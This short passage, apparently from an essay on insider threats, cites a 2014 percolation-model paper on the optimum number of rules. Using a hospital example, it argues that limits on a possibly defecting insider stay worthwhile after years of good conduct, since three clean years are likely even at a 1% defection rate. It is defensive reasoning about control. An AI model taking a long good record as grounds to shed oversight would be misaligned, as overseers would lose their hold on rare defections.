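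An organisation also has to keep its limits in place when nothing goes wrong. *Percolation Model of Insider Threats to Assess the Optimum Number of Rules* (2014) starts from the idea that an organisation can have too many rules as well as too few. It cites an economist's argument that after long enough without a crisis, regulation may fall to zero even when some is still worth having. A hospital whose defender has behaved well for three years will be tempted to drop the five-laptop limit, but at a p of 1% there is a 97% chance of three years without a defection.
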